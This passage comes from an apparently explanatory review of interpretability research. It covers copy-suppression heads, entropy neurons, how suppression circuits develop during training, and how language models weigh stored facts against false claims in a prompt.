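Both divergences compare the altered model's predictions with the intact model's and are averaged over web text. For example, if removing the head's direct effect moved the predictions by 0.100 and leaving only copy suppression moved them by 0.023, copy suppression would explain 77% of that effect. The 76.9% is therefore a share of one head's direct effect on the output and does not measure how much the head matters to the model. On the 1% of predictions that the head affected most, the figure rose to 88.1%. Restricting only what the head writes preserved 81.1% of its effect, and restricting only which words it reads from preserved 95.2%.

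The 76.9% figure depends a good deal on the choice of metric. KL divergence gives little weight to tokens that were already unlikely, which favours a mechanism that acts on likely ones. When McDougall and colleagues measured the size of the head's effect on the loss of each prediction, ignoring whether it helped or hurt, copy suppression recovered 45% of it. For the net effect on loss, where good and bad effects can cancel, it recovered 82%. The two filters also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads that don't suppress copies, although none scored as high as L10H7. A score of 50% on the KL measure is therefore little evidence that a head suppresses copies, and 76.9% is weaker evidence than it seems.

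The account of what triggers the head has a bigger gap. The ablation leaves L10H7's real attention shares in place, so it can't show that the model's prediction causes the attention. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed those shares using only the part of the residual stream that lies along the relevant unembedding vectors, they recovered 25% of the head's effect, or 61% after they included variants of each word and fitted two extra parameters per token. Something else in the stream also guides the head, but they did not identify it. In most of the worst failures, the head had attended to a capitalised word, so they thought the recomputation was missing real cases of copy suppression, rather than revealing another function of the head.

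### Self-repair in the name task

What triggers the heads can be tested directly in the name task, because the components that make the prediction are known. McDougall and colleagues replaced the signal that L10H7 and L11H10 receive from the name movers with one from a prompt about unrelated people. Both heads normally attend to "Mary" much more than to "John", but after the replacement the difference was only 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10. In another test, the more of one name mover's output was added to the heads' queries, the more they attended to "Mary". This also happened when only the part of that output along the unembedding vector for "Mary" was added.

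So the name movers excite the heads that oppose them. This is the case in the previous section's worked example where removing A shrinks B's contribution.

It also explains part of the puzzling 5%, because the negative heads push against "Mary" less once the name movers stop promoting her. McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the total compensation each later component accounts for:

share of component c = (y_c − x_c) / Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ).

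Here x is a component's contribution to the logit difference in the intact model and y is its contribution after the ablation. A head whose contribution goes from −2 to −0.5 has repaired 1.5, although it never favours "Mary". L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39% of the repair. This result covers one task in one model, and other tasks may depend on copy suppression much less.

Most of the remaining repair came from backup heads. In the intact model, the name movers' output makes these heads attend less to "Mary". Removing the name movers makes the backup heads attend to "Mary" more and copy the name to the output. McDougall and colleagues found the same relationship in the weights when they checked 141 names. They did not identify the signal that the backup heads respond to. Removing the part of the name movers' output along the unembedding vector for "Mary" made little difference to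 most backup heads.

The name movers therefore excite two heads that make "Mary" a less likely output and inhibit several that make it more likely. Assuming that heads inhibit each other when their outputs are opposed, and not when they agree, would get both relationships wrong.

L10H7 also inhibits L11H10, although both heads suppress copied words. Once L10H7 has lowered the score of "love", L11H10 has a weaker prediction to respond to and suppresses the word less. McDougall and colleagues attribute up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on loss to this path.

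### Correcting overconfidence

A head that lowers the score of a likely word can only help if the model overrates that word on average. Suppose that, before L10H7 acts, the model gives "love" a probability of 90%. If the head lowers the logit of "love" by 1, the probability falls to 77%. When "love" is right, the loss rises by 0.16, and when any other word is right, it falls by 0.84. The change therefore lowers the average loss if "love" is wrong more than 16% of the time. It would hurt a well-calibrated model, which would be wrong 10% of the time, but help an overconfident model that is wrong 20% of the time.

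Most heads in GPT-2 Small concentrate probability on fewer tokens and make the model more overconfident, whereas McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 spreads probability out and makes the model less overconfident. The benefit of L10H7 is an average over many small gains and losses. It makes the prediction worse in almost as many cases as it makes it better, as do most heads in the last three layers.

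This doesn't establish why training produced such a head. Perhaps it arose to limit overconfidence in general, or perhaps earlier heads learned to copy crudely and L10H7 arose to correct for this. McDougall and colleagues also considered that GPT-2 Small's shared matrix for embedding and unembedding creates a tendency to repeat the current token, which some head then has to cancel. That can't be the full explanation, because weaker copy suppression also occurs in Pythia, a family of open models that use separate matrices. The weak suppression of function words fits all three explanations. McDougall and colleagues also point out that a head's main use in a finished model need not be the reason it formed. Studies of training checkpoints can address why it formed more directly.

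None of these explanations involves rival goals. L10H7 does pass one test for a value, because it acts the same way across many situations, but it doesn't track any outcome. The mechanism implies that L10H7 will lower "yes" if earlier layers have copied "yes" from the prompt, and "no" if they have copied "no", whatever the question was. It also implies that the suppression grows with the strength of the earlier layers' prediction, and that when they stop predicting a copied word, L10H7 has nothing to suppress. In the bidding picture, by contrast, a bid for honesty remains even when nothing is bidding for deception.

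### Neurons and features that lower confidence

GPT-2 Small and several other models also contain "entropy neurons", which make a prediction less confident by flattening the whole probability distribution instead of suppressing one word. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues worked out how these neurons flatten the distribution in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024).

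Entropy neurons sit in the last layer and have large output weights, yet they have almost no direct effect on any logit. In GPT-2 Small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, and the unembedding matrix maps about a dozen of them to almost nothing. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those dimensions, so their output increases the stream's size without favouring any token. The model divides the stream by its size just before unembedding, so every logit shrinks. For example, if two candidates have logits of 3 and 0, the first has a probability of 95%. If the divisor grows by half, the logits become 2 and 0, and the first candidate's probability falls to 88%, though the order of the candidates stays the same.

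Researchers who follow the usual advice and hold the scaling factor σ fixed can't see this mechanism. Stolfo and colleagues used this to test for the mechanism. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once with σ free to change and once with σ fixed, and compared the effects on loss. The two effects were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons but differed substantially for six entropy neurons. In some cases, most of the effect disappeared when σ was fixed.

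One of these neurons behaves much like L10H7. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100-token passages so that the model could confidently predict the second copy from the first. The neuron became more active during the second copy. When they capped its activation at its average from the first copy, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been making the model much less confident. On ordinary web text, the neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right and prevented large losses when the model was confidently wrong.

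Induction heads also help activate the neuron that reduces confidence in their copied predictions. Stolfo and colleagues disabled GPT-2 Small's three strongest induction heads by making them attend only to the first token of the text. Disabling the most important one reduced the neuron's activity considerably, and disabling all three brought it close to its level during the first copy. This neuron acts on all tokens, whereas L10H7 acts mostly on one word and its variants.

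Stolfo and colleagues also identified "token frequency neurons", which shift a model's predictions toward or away from the general frequency of each token. One such neuron in a Pythia model suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. Because the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often, this brings its predictions closer to the general frequencies, an effect that someone reading only the weights might miss.

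Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they often saw late-layer features that are active just before a particular token but have strong negative weights to that token. When the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features that promote "Austin" are active, and so is one that suppresses it. Another feature suppresses "rabbit" just before the model ends a line of verse with it, but promotes the fragments "ra" and "bit".

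Lindsey and colleagues suspect that these features regulate confidence, but say they don't know the features' exact role, why they are so common or why they appear only in late layers. "Austin" doesn't appear in the prompt, so this can't be copy suppression in the strict sense. The features might respond to predictions in general, in which case the promoting features would switch on the features that oppose them, as the name movers do. Or they might respond to the same evidence that makes "Austin" likely, in which case the two sets of features would push in opposite directions without one activating the other. The examples don't distinguish between these possibilities.

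### Suppression heads in other models

Most of the evidence for a dedicated suppression head comes from GPT-2 Small, which is tiny by current standards. McDougall and colleagues repeated their QK test on GPT-2 Medium, and the two heads that stood out were among the three that most strongly suppressed the correct name in that model. But the researchers say they don't understand the mechanism in larger models.

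Whether a suppression head helps or hurts the model's answer also varies between models. In GPT-2 Medium, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a head that helps by suppressing the repeated name, "John" in the example. The heads that steer its attention are mostly different from those that steer the name movers. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) finds similar helpful heads in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In each model, it selects the head whose replacement by an average most weakens the preference for the right name. From the last position, the selected heads give the second "John" an average of 93%, 34% and 53% of their attention respectively. This method can only find suppressors that help with the task. It would have missed L10H7, which suppresses the right name, so the results don't show whether these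 models also have heads like that one.

The best evidence for a larger model comes from *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which replicates three earlier studies. It examines L10H7 and L11H10 in GPT-2 and three heads in Pythia-6.9B. Earlier work had credited these heads with favouring true answers over false statements in the prompt. The study found that strengthening such heads also makes a *true* answer less likely if the prompt has already stated it, as one would expect if they suppress copies rather than detect falsehood. However, the Pythia heads were more specialised by subject matter than those in GPT-2. The results also show only that the heads suppress copies in general, and don't establish that the model's own prediction triggers this suppression.

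Copy suppression can also occur without an earlier head's copying to trigger it. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) trained very small models to sort lists and found pairs of heads that attend to the same tokens, one copying them and the other suppressing them. In GPT-2 Small, the suppressing heads mostly come after the copying heads and read their output. In the sorting models, the two heads work in parallel, so neither can read the other's output, and the suppressing head can't be reacting to the copying head's mistakes. It still seems to help by slightly adjusting the copying head's output.

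Suppression in larger models can also be spread over many components. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told Meta's Llama-2-chat models to complete a factual statement truthfully but forbade the correct word. They split the model into more than 1,000 components and ranked them by how much each helped suppress the forbidden word. It took about 35 of them to reproduce the full effect reliably. A prohibition in the prompt is a different trigger from an overconfident copy, so there is no reason to expect a single head to suppress words in both cases.

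## How suppression and competition develop during training

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Researchers can compare checkpoints to see which parts of the model formed first, which they can't determine from the finished model alone. They need to know this order to tell whether a suppressing head arose to correct an earlier copying mechanism. Each Pythia model comes with 154 checkpoints.

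### A period of worse-than-chance answers

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Tejas Dahiya and Cole Blondin ran the name task on checkpoints of three Pythia models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. A model that guessed would prefer the right name ("Mary" in the earlier example) to the repeated "John" half the time. The models started near that level, got worse, and then recovered almost completely. They did worst after 1,000 to 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, when they preferred the right name on only 32%, 29% and 36% of prompts.

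The models were improving overall during the dip. The 160M model's loss on ordinary text fell steadily from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. The dip also appeared in all nine additional 160M runs, which varied the random seed, the order of the data or the starting weights. But the dip was only in the relative preference between two names that both had low probability. At its lowest point, the 160M model gave "John" a probability of 2.4% and "Mary" 1.2%, and its top prediction was some other token on almost 99% of prompts.

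To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of one head at a time and selected the heads whose replacement helped the right name. In the 160M model, they selected 21 of 144 heads. They then replaced the output of all 21 with averages from prompts in which no name repeats, and tested the effect on new names and sentences. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" rose by 0.80. The same procedure raised it by 0.29 in the 410M model and 0.38 in the 1B model.

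This shows that the heads did harm, but not that they copied names. To test for copying, the researchers changed only what these heads read at the first "John", substituting information from a prompt with a different name there. In the 160M model, the logit of "John" fell by 2.0 and that of the substituted name rose by 2.3, so the heads were passing on whichever name they read.

### Tracing the suppressing heads backward

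The helpful suppression heads from the previous section are L8H9 in the 160M model, L12H12 in the 410M model and L11H0 in the 1B model. Dahiya and Blondin selected them at the last checkpoint because replacing them with an average weakened the preference for the right name the most. They then followed the same heads through earlier checkpoints.

| Model and head | Attention to second "John", lowest point → end | Logit difference at lowest point | With the mature head's weights | At end of training |
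|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M, L8H9 | 0.9% → 93% | −0.75 | +0.85 | +3.79 |
| 410M, L12H12 | 6% → 34% | −0.70 | +1.88 | +3.09 |
| 1B, L11H0 | 1% → 53% | −0.54 | +0.98 | +3.23 |

At step 2,000, when the model was most wrong, L8H9 was nearly inactive, contributing −0.03 to the logit of "John". Its contribution was −1.3 at step 3,000, when the model was recovering, and −6.2 at the end of training. L12H12 also became active around the time of the recovery, but its attention to "John" peaked at 72% and later fell by half. L11H0 was measured only twice, so its timing is unclear.

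The fourth column of the table shows the effect of copying the mature head's weights into the model at its lowest point and changing nothing else. This closed 35%, 68% and 41% of the gap to the finished model. Copying in eight randomly chosen mature heads closed at most 11%. Multiplying the output of the early L8H9 by 16 left the model below chance, so the head had to learn a different computation rather than perform the same one more strongly.

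Dahiya and Blondin caution that the large effect of replacing each head can't independently support their choice of heads, because they chose the heads for that effect. The attention shares and direct contributions describe what the chosen heads do, but don't confirm the choice either. The transplant is a separate test, but it shows only that the mature head is enough for a partial rescue. Without L8H9, the finished 160M model still prefers the right name on 78% of prompts, so other components matter too. Dahiya and Blondin also don't claim that the pattern is universal. A similar intervention on subject-verb agreement had a small positive effect throughout training and never reversed.

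Backward tracing also follows only the heads that matter at the end of training, so it can miss heads that mattered earlier. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) examined induction heads in three models of about 1 billion parameters and found that the set present when the circuit formed overlapped with the final set by only about a third. Some of the strongest early heads were no longer induction heads at the end. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found that Pythia-1B carries information about whether a subject is singular or plural mainly through one head early in training and through another later. Other heads could therefore have suppressed "John" during the dip, though too weakly to prevent it, and stopped afterwards.

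The copying heads and L8H9 have opposite effects on "John", but the experiments don't show that either inhibits the other. In the 160M model, 14 of the 21 copying heads are in layer 8 or earlier, so L8H9 can't affect them within a forward pass. The copying heads could influence L8H9, since GPT-2 Small's copying heads excite the heads that oppose them, but nobody has tested this here. The recovery also involved changes in the copying heads, not just a new suppressor outweighing them. Later in training, replacing the copying heads no longer helped consistently, and in the 160M model they eventually became useful.

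### Two strategies that need the same heads

Training can also replace one strategy with another. A model that learns in context uses examples in its prompt without changing its weights, and in some experiments this ability appears and then fades. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examines why this happens, using a two-layer transformer without MLPs. Each sequence showed two handwritten characters with their labels, then a new drawing of one of them for the model to label. The model could either look up the label in the prompt or memorise the labels of all 12,800 characters.

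When the two labels in the prompt were swapped, the model followed the prompt early in training but gave the memorised label later. The later strategy still relied partly on the prompt, because it worked only if the right label appeared somewhere in it.

Both strategies use second-layer heads that attend to a label and copy it to the output. In-context learning also needs first-layer heads that attend to the previous token, so that each label's position holds information about the character before it. In the later strategy, these first-layer heads attend to their own position instead. Singh and colleagues put the final second-layer weights into earlier checkpoints and found that behaviour barely changed after the initial phase of training. Fixing the first layer and the embedding, however, stopped the shift between strategies.

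The strategies also help each other. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a new network struggled, but it learned quickly when given second-layer weights from a network that had ended up with the memorising strategy. Singh and colleagues summarise the relationship in a toy model:

loss = (L_context + μ) · L_memory + α · ‖a ⊗ d‖².

L_context and L_memory measure how far each strategy is from working, and both depend on shared second-layer parts. The vectors a and d represent the first-layer parts that each strategy needs. The last term is zero only if one of them is zero, and μ gives the memorising strategy a long-run advantage. When d is slower to learn than a, in-context learning rises first and then disappears.

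The researchers put the competition term in by hand, so the toy model can't prove that the strategies exclude each other. But it suggested a useful experiment, in which in-context learning persisted when the character in the prompt was exactly the same drawing as the one to be labelled, which makes that strategy easier.

The strategies here compete over what the first-layer heads do. Training changes those heads until they no longer support in-context learning, and removing another circuit would not undo those changes. If an active circuit were only inhibiting the in-context learning circuit, removing the inhibitor would restore it.

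### Algorithms that compete for the output

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, measured competition by its effect on predictions. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. A model can estimate the chain's probabilities from the sequence itself (inference) or work out which memorised training chains it resembles (retrieval). Either approach can use the frequencies of single states or of pairs, which makes four algorithms. The researchers fitted the model's predictions as a weighted average:

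p_model ≈ Σₐ wₐ · pₐ, with weights that are never negative and add up to one.

With 64 training chains, inference from pairs came to dominate, but after about 1,000 steps retrieval from pairs slowly overtook it because retrieval predicts the training chains better. Retrieval generalises worse, so the model's predictions for new chains deteriorated. A weighted combination of the strategies fit the model's behaviour almost perfectly, and weights fitted only on the training chains correctly predicted this decline.

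The algorithms compete for influence over the output, but the fit doesn't show whether they inhibit one another. The weights must add up to one, so a rise in one forces a fall in others, just as with softmax probabilities. A good fit also doesn't require four separate circuits. In a preliminary analysis of the model's internals, Park and colleagues could reconstruct the training chains' probabilities from MLP neurons once the model had returned to retrieval, but not while inference dominated. This suggests that the memorised information was absent during the inference phase, rather than present and suppressed.

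Timing alone can determine which circuit a network develops. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a "kinetic competition" in which a network near the boundary either develops an induction head or memorises, with few cases in between. This sharp split can occur because one circuit forms abruptly, even if neither circuit inhibits the other.

### Memorising and generalising circuits

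Some small networks answer every training example correctly long before they can answer new ones, a delay researchers call grokking. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute it to a memorising circuit that forms quickly and a generalising circuit that forms slowly. Their simplified model adds the two circuits' logits:

logits = w_G · o_G + w_M · o_M.

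On training examples both circuits raise the right answer. They conflict only on new examples, where the memorising circuit favours wrong answers.

In this account, the circuits compete for weight norm, the overall size of the network's parameters. Weight decay, a common training method, penalises the square of that norm. If the memorising circuit needs a norm of 10 to give the right answer a logit of 5, and the generalising circuit needs only 6, their penalties are in the ratio of 100 to 36. Training can therefore lower the total loss by strengthening the generalising circuit and letting the memorising one shrink. Once the generalising circuit gives the correct answers high probability, the training examples do little to stop weight decay from shrinking the memorising circuit.

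A memorising circuit needs more norm as the number of examples grows, but a generalising one doesn't. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted a critical dataset size below which memorising needs less norm than generalising. They trained one-layer transformers to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, then continued training on a subset of the data. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on new examples fell from 100% to nearly zero, and that size didn't depend on the strength of the weight decay. Near the critical size, at least 6 of 200 runs settled at middling accuracy, as one would expect if the circuits were evenly matched. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) studies a related reversal in which rules recede within a single pretraining run on natural text, and links it to how often the text supports the rule.

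Norm can't be the whole explanation. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking without weight decay while the total norm kept rising. Varma and colleagues had already acknowledged that grokking can occur without weight decay, and they suspect that something else about gradient descent favours the generalising circuit. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain what the circuits compete for when there is no weight decay.

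In the simplified model, one circuit weakens the other only across training steps, by changing which weights are kept. Neither inhibits the other within a trained network, so deleting the generalising circuit would leave the memorising circuit's contribution unchanged.

### Correction without a second objective

The order of events in Pythia fits the idea that suppression arises to correct earlier copying. But Dahiya and Blondin don't know why copying comes first, and they didn't block it to see whether suppression would still develop. Their experiments with new models do show that a common rule with rarer exceptions can produce a similar dip and recovery.

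In the simplest version of the experiment, researchers trained two-layer transformers on sequences of three symbols. In 90 to 98% of examples, the symbols were all different and the answer was the last one. In the rest, the exceptions, the third symbol repeated the first and the answer was the middle one. In all ten runs, accuracy on the exceptions fell below chance. In nine, replacing the repeated symbol helped at one checkpoint and hurt at the next, so the information it carried had gone from harmful to useful. The researchers didn't examine the internal mechanism, so these results don't show that a suppression head formed.

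The mix of training data also matters. Models trained on Wikipedia text with name-task sentences in 5% or 15% of sequences dipped below chance, then reached about 90% accuracy on new names. At 30% there was no dip, and without any such sentences the model never learned the task. Two other models, trained only on ordinary web text, developed the harmful response to repetition but never a strong correction, so suppression doesn't follow automatically from copying.

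The Pythia models were trained only to predict the next token, and L8H9 improves those predictions by lowering the logit of a name that other heads had promoted too much. A component that suppresses an output that another promotes is therefore not, by itself, evidence of rival values. This doesn't refute shard theory, which allows one training signal to produce several values.

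## Conflicts between stored facts and the text of the prompt

In the name task, the answer is a word in the prompt. Researchers can also write prompts in which the text favours one answer and the model's training favours another. The usual design asserts something false about a subject the model knows, then has the model complete a sentence about that subject:

"Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by"

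A model that relies on its training continues with "Apple", and one that relies on the prompt continues with "Google". Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, built 10,000 such prompts from CounterFact, a collection of statements that each come with a true and a false ending. They scored each component by

Δ = (contribution to the logit of "Google") − (contribution to the logit of "Apple").

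A component favours the asserted word if its Δ is positive and the stored fact if its Δ is negative. A negative Δ can come from raising "Apple" or lowering "Google".

### How the fact gains in GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small gave the word asserted in the prompt a higher logit than the factual word on 96% of the prompts. At the last position, both logits rise from below 1 in the early layers to about 15 in the final layer, and they differ clearly only after the fifth layer. Attention heads contribute more to this difference than MLPs do.

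A few heads account for much of the effect. L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 and L10H10 strongly promote the asserted word, and the first three are the name movers that copy "Mary" in the name task. L10H7 and L11H10, the two heads that suppress copied words, supply about 70% of the model's total negative Δ.

Ortu and colleagues found that the heads that favour the fact and the heads that copy from the prompt both attend mainly to "Google", even though early layers have added information about Apple at "iPhone". The copying heads raise the logit of "Google", while two heads that favour the fact, L10H7 and L11H10, contribute −1.13 and −1.05 to it, the lowest values of any heads in the model. These two heads do not promote "Apple" either, since they contribute less to its logit than the average head in their layers.

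The two heads therefore make the factual answer more likely by lowering the score of the word asserted in the prompt. They lower the logit of "Google" by about 2.2. If the logits without the heads were 16 for "Google" and 15 for "Apple", this would reduce "Google" to 13.8, and the model would answer "Apple" although neither head had raised that word's score. Copy suppression is enough to produce this result, so the heads need no information about who developed the iPhone.

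When Ortu and colleagues ablated heads L10H7 and L11H10 together, factual answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%, so about five in six of them had depended on these heads. That is only about 350 of the 10,000 prompts. On most of the others, the model predicted the asserted word even with both heads intact. Ablating the heads together made sense because L10H7 inhibits L11H10, so removing L10H7 alone would probably have strengthened L11H10's effect.

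They also tried the opposite, multiplying the two heads' attention from the last position to "Google" by five. Factual answers rose from 4% to 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised them from 30% to 50%. The multiplication came after the softmax, so the attention shares no longer added up to one, and a share of 0.4 would have become 2. The result confirms the direction of the heads' effect but exaggerates how large it could be in an ordinary run.

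None of these experiments measured whether the two groups of heads affect each other. In the name task, the name movers activate L10H7 and L11H10 by predicting the word that these two heads then suppress. If the same happens here, the heads that favour the fact are active largely because other heads are copying "Google", and removing the copying heads would weaken the heads that favour the fact. Those heads would then be correcting the copying rather than supporting the fact independently.

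### Memory heads and context heads

In a larger model, a head might retrieve the fact itself. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) looked for such heads with prompts that state a false capital, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". It paired countries with false capitals to make 62,992 prompts and checked whether the model's reply contained the true capital ("Warsaw" in this example) or the false one ("London").

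Pythia-1.4B gave the stored capital more often for countries that appeared frequently in its training text, and it copied the false city from the prompt less often when that city was also common in the training text. Larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters tested, also gave the stored capital more often.

Yu and colleagues then used direct logit attribution on 200 prompts to find heads that consistently favoured one answer. They chose a "memory head" in layer 15 and an "in-context head" in layer 19, and multiplied each head's output by a factor α. Setting α to −0.7 for the memory head made Pythia-1.4B give the city asserted in the prompt on 88% of all prompts and the stored capital on only 4%. Because a negative α reverses the head's output, this result exaggerates the head's normal influence. The other interventions had weaker effects, and it was harder to make the model give the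 stored capital than to make it copy the city from the prompt.

These heads were chosen by a logit difference, which doesn't show whether the memory head raises "Warsaw" or lowers "London". The words its weights promote don't settle this either. Yu and colleagues report that they are geographic, which would fit retrieval, but Campregher and colleagues found words for places and languages in the weights of L20H18, one of the Pythia-6.9B heads that appear to suppress copied words.

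In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence of retrieval. They gave GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 Small, a false statement such as "The capital of France is Rome" and then asked for the capital. They blocked attention from the last position to one part of the prompt at a time. When the model was answering from memory, blocking attention to "Rome" made the stored answer more likely, while blocking attention to "France" in the false statement made it less likely. So the last position seems to draw the stored answer from the country's name and the prompt's answer from the false city.

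The researchers also ranked heads by how sensitive each answer was to them, calling the top 5% for stored answers "memory heads" and the top 5% for asserted answers "context heads." Then they checked which token each head promoted most. Memory heads promoted the stored capital much more often than context heads did. At least some memory heads therefore raise the stored capital's score, unlike L10H7 and L11H10 in GPT-2 Small.

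For their interventions, Jin and colleagues ranked heads again by path patching. They took a head's output from a run in which a placeholder replaced the false city and measured

score = (P_asserted − P_stored in the intact run) − (P_asserted − P_stored with the replacement).

If the city asserted in the prompt leads by 30 percentage points in the intact run and by 10 after the replacement, the head scores 20. The researchers used a similar score for the stored answer, then removed the heads that worked most against the source, memory or prompt, that they wanted the model to use.

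| Model | Stored answers, before → after removing heads that oppose them | Asserted answers, before → after removing heads that oppose them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 59.2% → 97.9% | 40.8% → 68.9% |
| GPT-J | 37.5% → 93.3% | 62.5% → 99.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 46.3% → 98.1% | 53.7% → 97.4% |

Across eight models, the average share of stored answers rose from 49.7% to 93.7%. In the opposite experiment, the average share of answers asserted in the prompt rose from 50.3% to 88.8%. Instructing a model to answer from memory was far less reliable, and in GPT-2 XL it lowered the share of stored answers from 59.2% to 12.5%.

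The heads chosen using questions about capitals also affected other relations, but unevenly. In GPT-2 XL, the share of stored answers rose from 42.2% to 74.4% for official languages, but only from 37.2% to 50.9% for questions about countries. Jin and colleagues concluded that these were universal memory and context heads, which seems too strong given the uneven results. They acknowledge that the heads may have other functions and that they did not measure how removing them affects the model's general abilities.

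They suggest that the two kinds of heads may be mutually exclusive during a conflict, but their experiments don't test this. They computed the path-patching score while holding all other heads at their original outputs, so it can't measure one head's effect on another. After removing one group, they measured the model's answers, not the activity of the other group. All these results would also be explained if the two groups pushed the model toward different answers without either inhibiting the other.

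### What two replications found

In 2025, two teams at the University of Amsterdam repeated the experiments of Ortu and colleagues. Both confirmed the main finding that, in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-6.9B, a few attention heads promote the word asserted in the prompt and a few others favour the stored fact by suppressing that word. The size of the effect depended heavily on the prompts.

Campregher and colleagues varied how much attention L10H7 and L11H10 pay to the asserted word, and also the form of the sentences. One variant replaced the first sentence with "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google." The table gives the number of factual answers in 10,000 prompts for each multiplier α:

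| Form of first → second sentence | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 5 | α = 10 | α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain → plain | 65 | 412 | 1,377 | 5,032 | 5,274 | 70 |
| "Consider" → plain | 506 | 2,186 | 4,895 | 7,651 | 5,427 | 9 |
| "Consider" → "Consider" | 6 | 45 | 267 | 2,896 | 4,481 | 61 |

The first two values in the top row match the 0.65% and 4.13% in the original study. Factual answers increase steadily, then collapse at α = 100 because the model produces words that are neither answer. Strengthening random heads in the same layers had little effect up to α = 10, so the rise isn't a general effect of changing attention.

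The intact model also gives the fact five times as often when the first sentence has the "Consider" form and the second is plain. This is probably because matching sentences make the model more likely to end the second exactly as the first ended. The experiment therefore measures the model's tendency to repeat text verbatim as well as its reliance on the prompt's claims.

These heads suppress true statements as well as false ones. When Campregher and colleagues used a true assertion, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by", GPT-2 gave the true answer less than 90% of the time at α = 5 and less than 70% at α = 10. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at α = 10, and its wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also".

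The same study found that the subject contains the correct answer in 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, as in "Honda Aviator". At α = 10, the model gave the correct answer on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the others, where 45% of its answers were neither of the two competing words. Many of the original "factual" answers may therefore have been copied from the subject. In Pythia-6.9B, fewer than 30% of the prompts contain the answer, and on the rest, strengthening the heads raised factual answers from about 30% to 40%. So the larger model seems to recall more facts, but the intervention helps it less than the headline figure suggests.

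*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reports another flaw in the prompts. The original study intended to include only facts that the model already completed correctly, but the model's top prediction was correct for only 5,179 of the 10,000 facts in GPT-2 Small's set and 9,137 in Pythia-6.9B's. The main results held after the team rebuilt both sets.

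They then replaced the second sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". GPT-2 Small's share of factual answers was 49.8% on these prompts, compared with 5% on the original form. Rewording seems to have raised this share about as much as multiplying the heads' attention by five, which gave 46% on the original form, although the two sets of prompts contain somewhat different facts.

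Doing both produced the clearest sign that the heads don't supply facts. Among 4,329 questions, strengthening the heads cut answers with the asserted word from 2,171 to 175 but raised factual answers only from 2,158 to 2,751. The other 1,403 answers used neither word, so most of the displaced answers did not become correct.

The opening word mattered less. With "Review" in place of "Redefine", GPT-2 Small gave the fact on 1.9% of prompts, and with "Assess" on 6.4%. Strengthening the heads raised factual answers to between 31% and 50% for every opening word that Dotsinski and colleagues tried. Subject matter made a larger difference. With the heads strengthened, the model gave the fact more often than the asserted word for cars, computers and the internet, but still gave the asserted word more often in all other categories. In most prompts about cars and computers, the product's name contains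 the company's.

Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model of about the same size as Pythia-6.9B, fits the pattern least well. Only one head, L27H20, strongly promoted the asserted word. Switching it off, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the fact, raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues don't know whether more components are involved in this model or whether direct logit attribution misses the important ones. They also could not explain why about half of each word's logit appeared in the last layer.

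### Heads that serve both sources

Campregher and colleagues found that two heads in Pythia-6.9B, L18H10 and L24H5, favour the stored fact for some categories of answer and the asserted word for others. A label such as "memory head", which implies that a head always favours the same source, would therefore be misleading for them. Their average Δ over all prompts is almost zero, so a study that ranks heads by that average would overlook them, although L24H5 has a large effect on many individual prompts.

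A head's role can also depend on the form of the conflict. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) used prompts that replace the true answer with a false one to identify the four strongest context heads. Two of them acted as memory heads when the conflicting text was more coherent. The study concludes that a component's role depends on what it receives from earlier layers. Four heads are a small sample, but even one reversal is a problem for attempts to control a model by permanently strengthening or removing a head. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) likewise warns that intervening on one head may not steer a model reliably, citing evidence that heads can change roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly.

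Variable roles fit a copy-suppressing head well, because it can favour the stored fact only when the text contains a rival word to suppress. They fit the bidding picture less well, because a shard's strength may vary with context, but the direction it pushes should not change with the wording of the same conflict. Each value could still consist of many heads whose roles shift, but that claim would need evidence that some larger group of heads keeps a constant direction.

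### Words gain from merely appearing in the prompt

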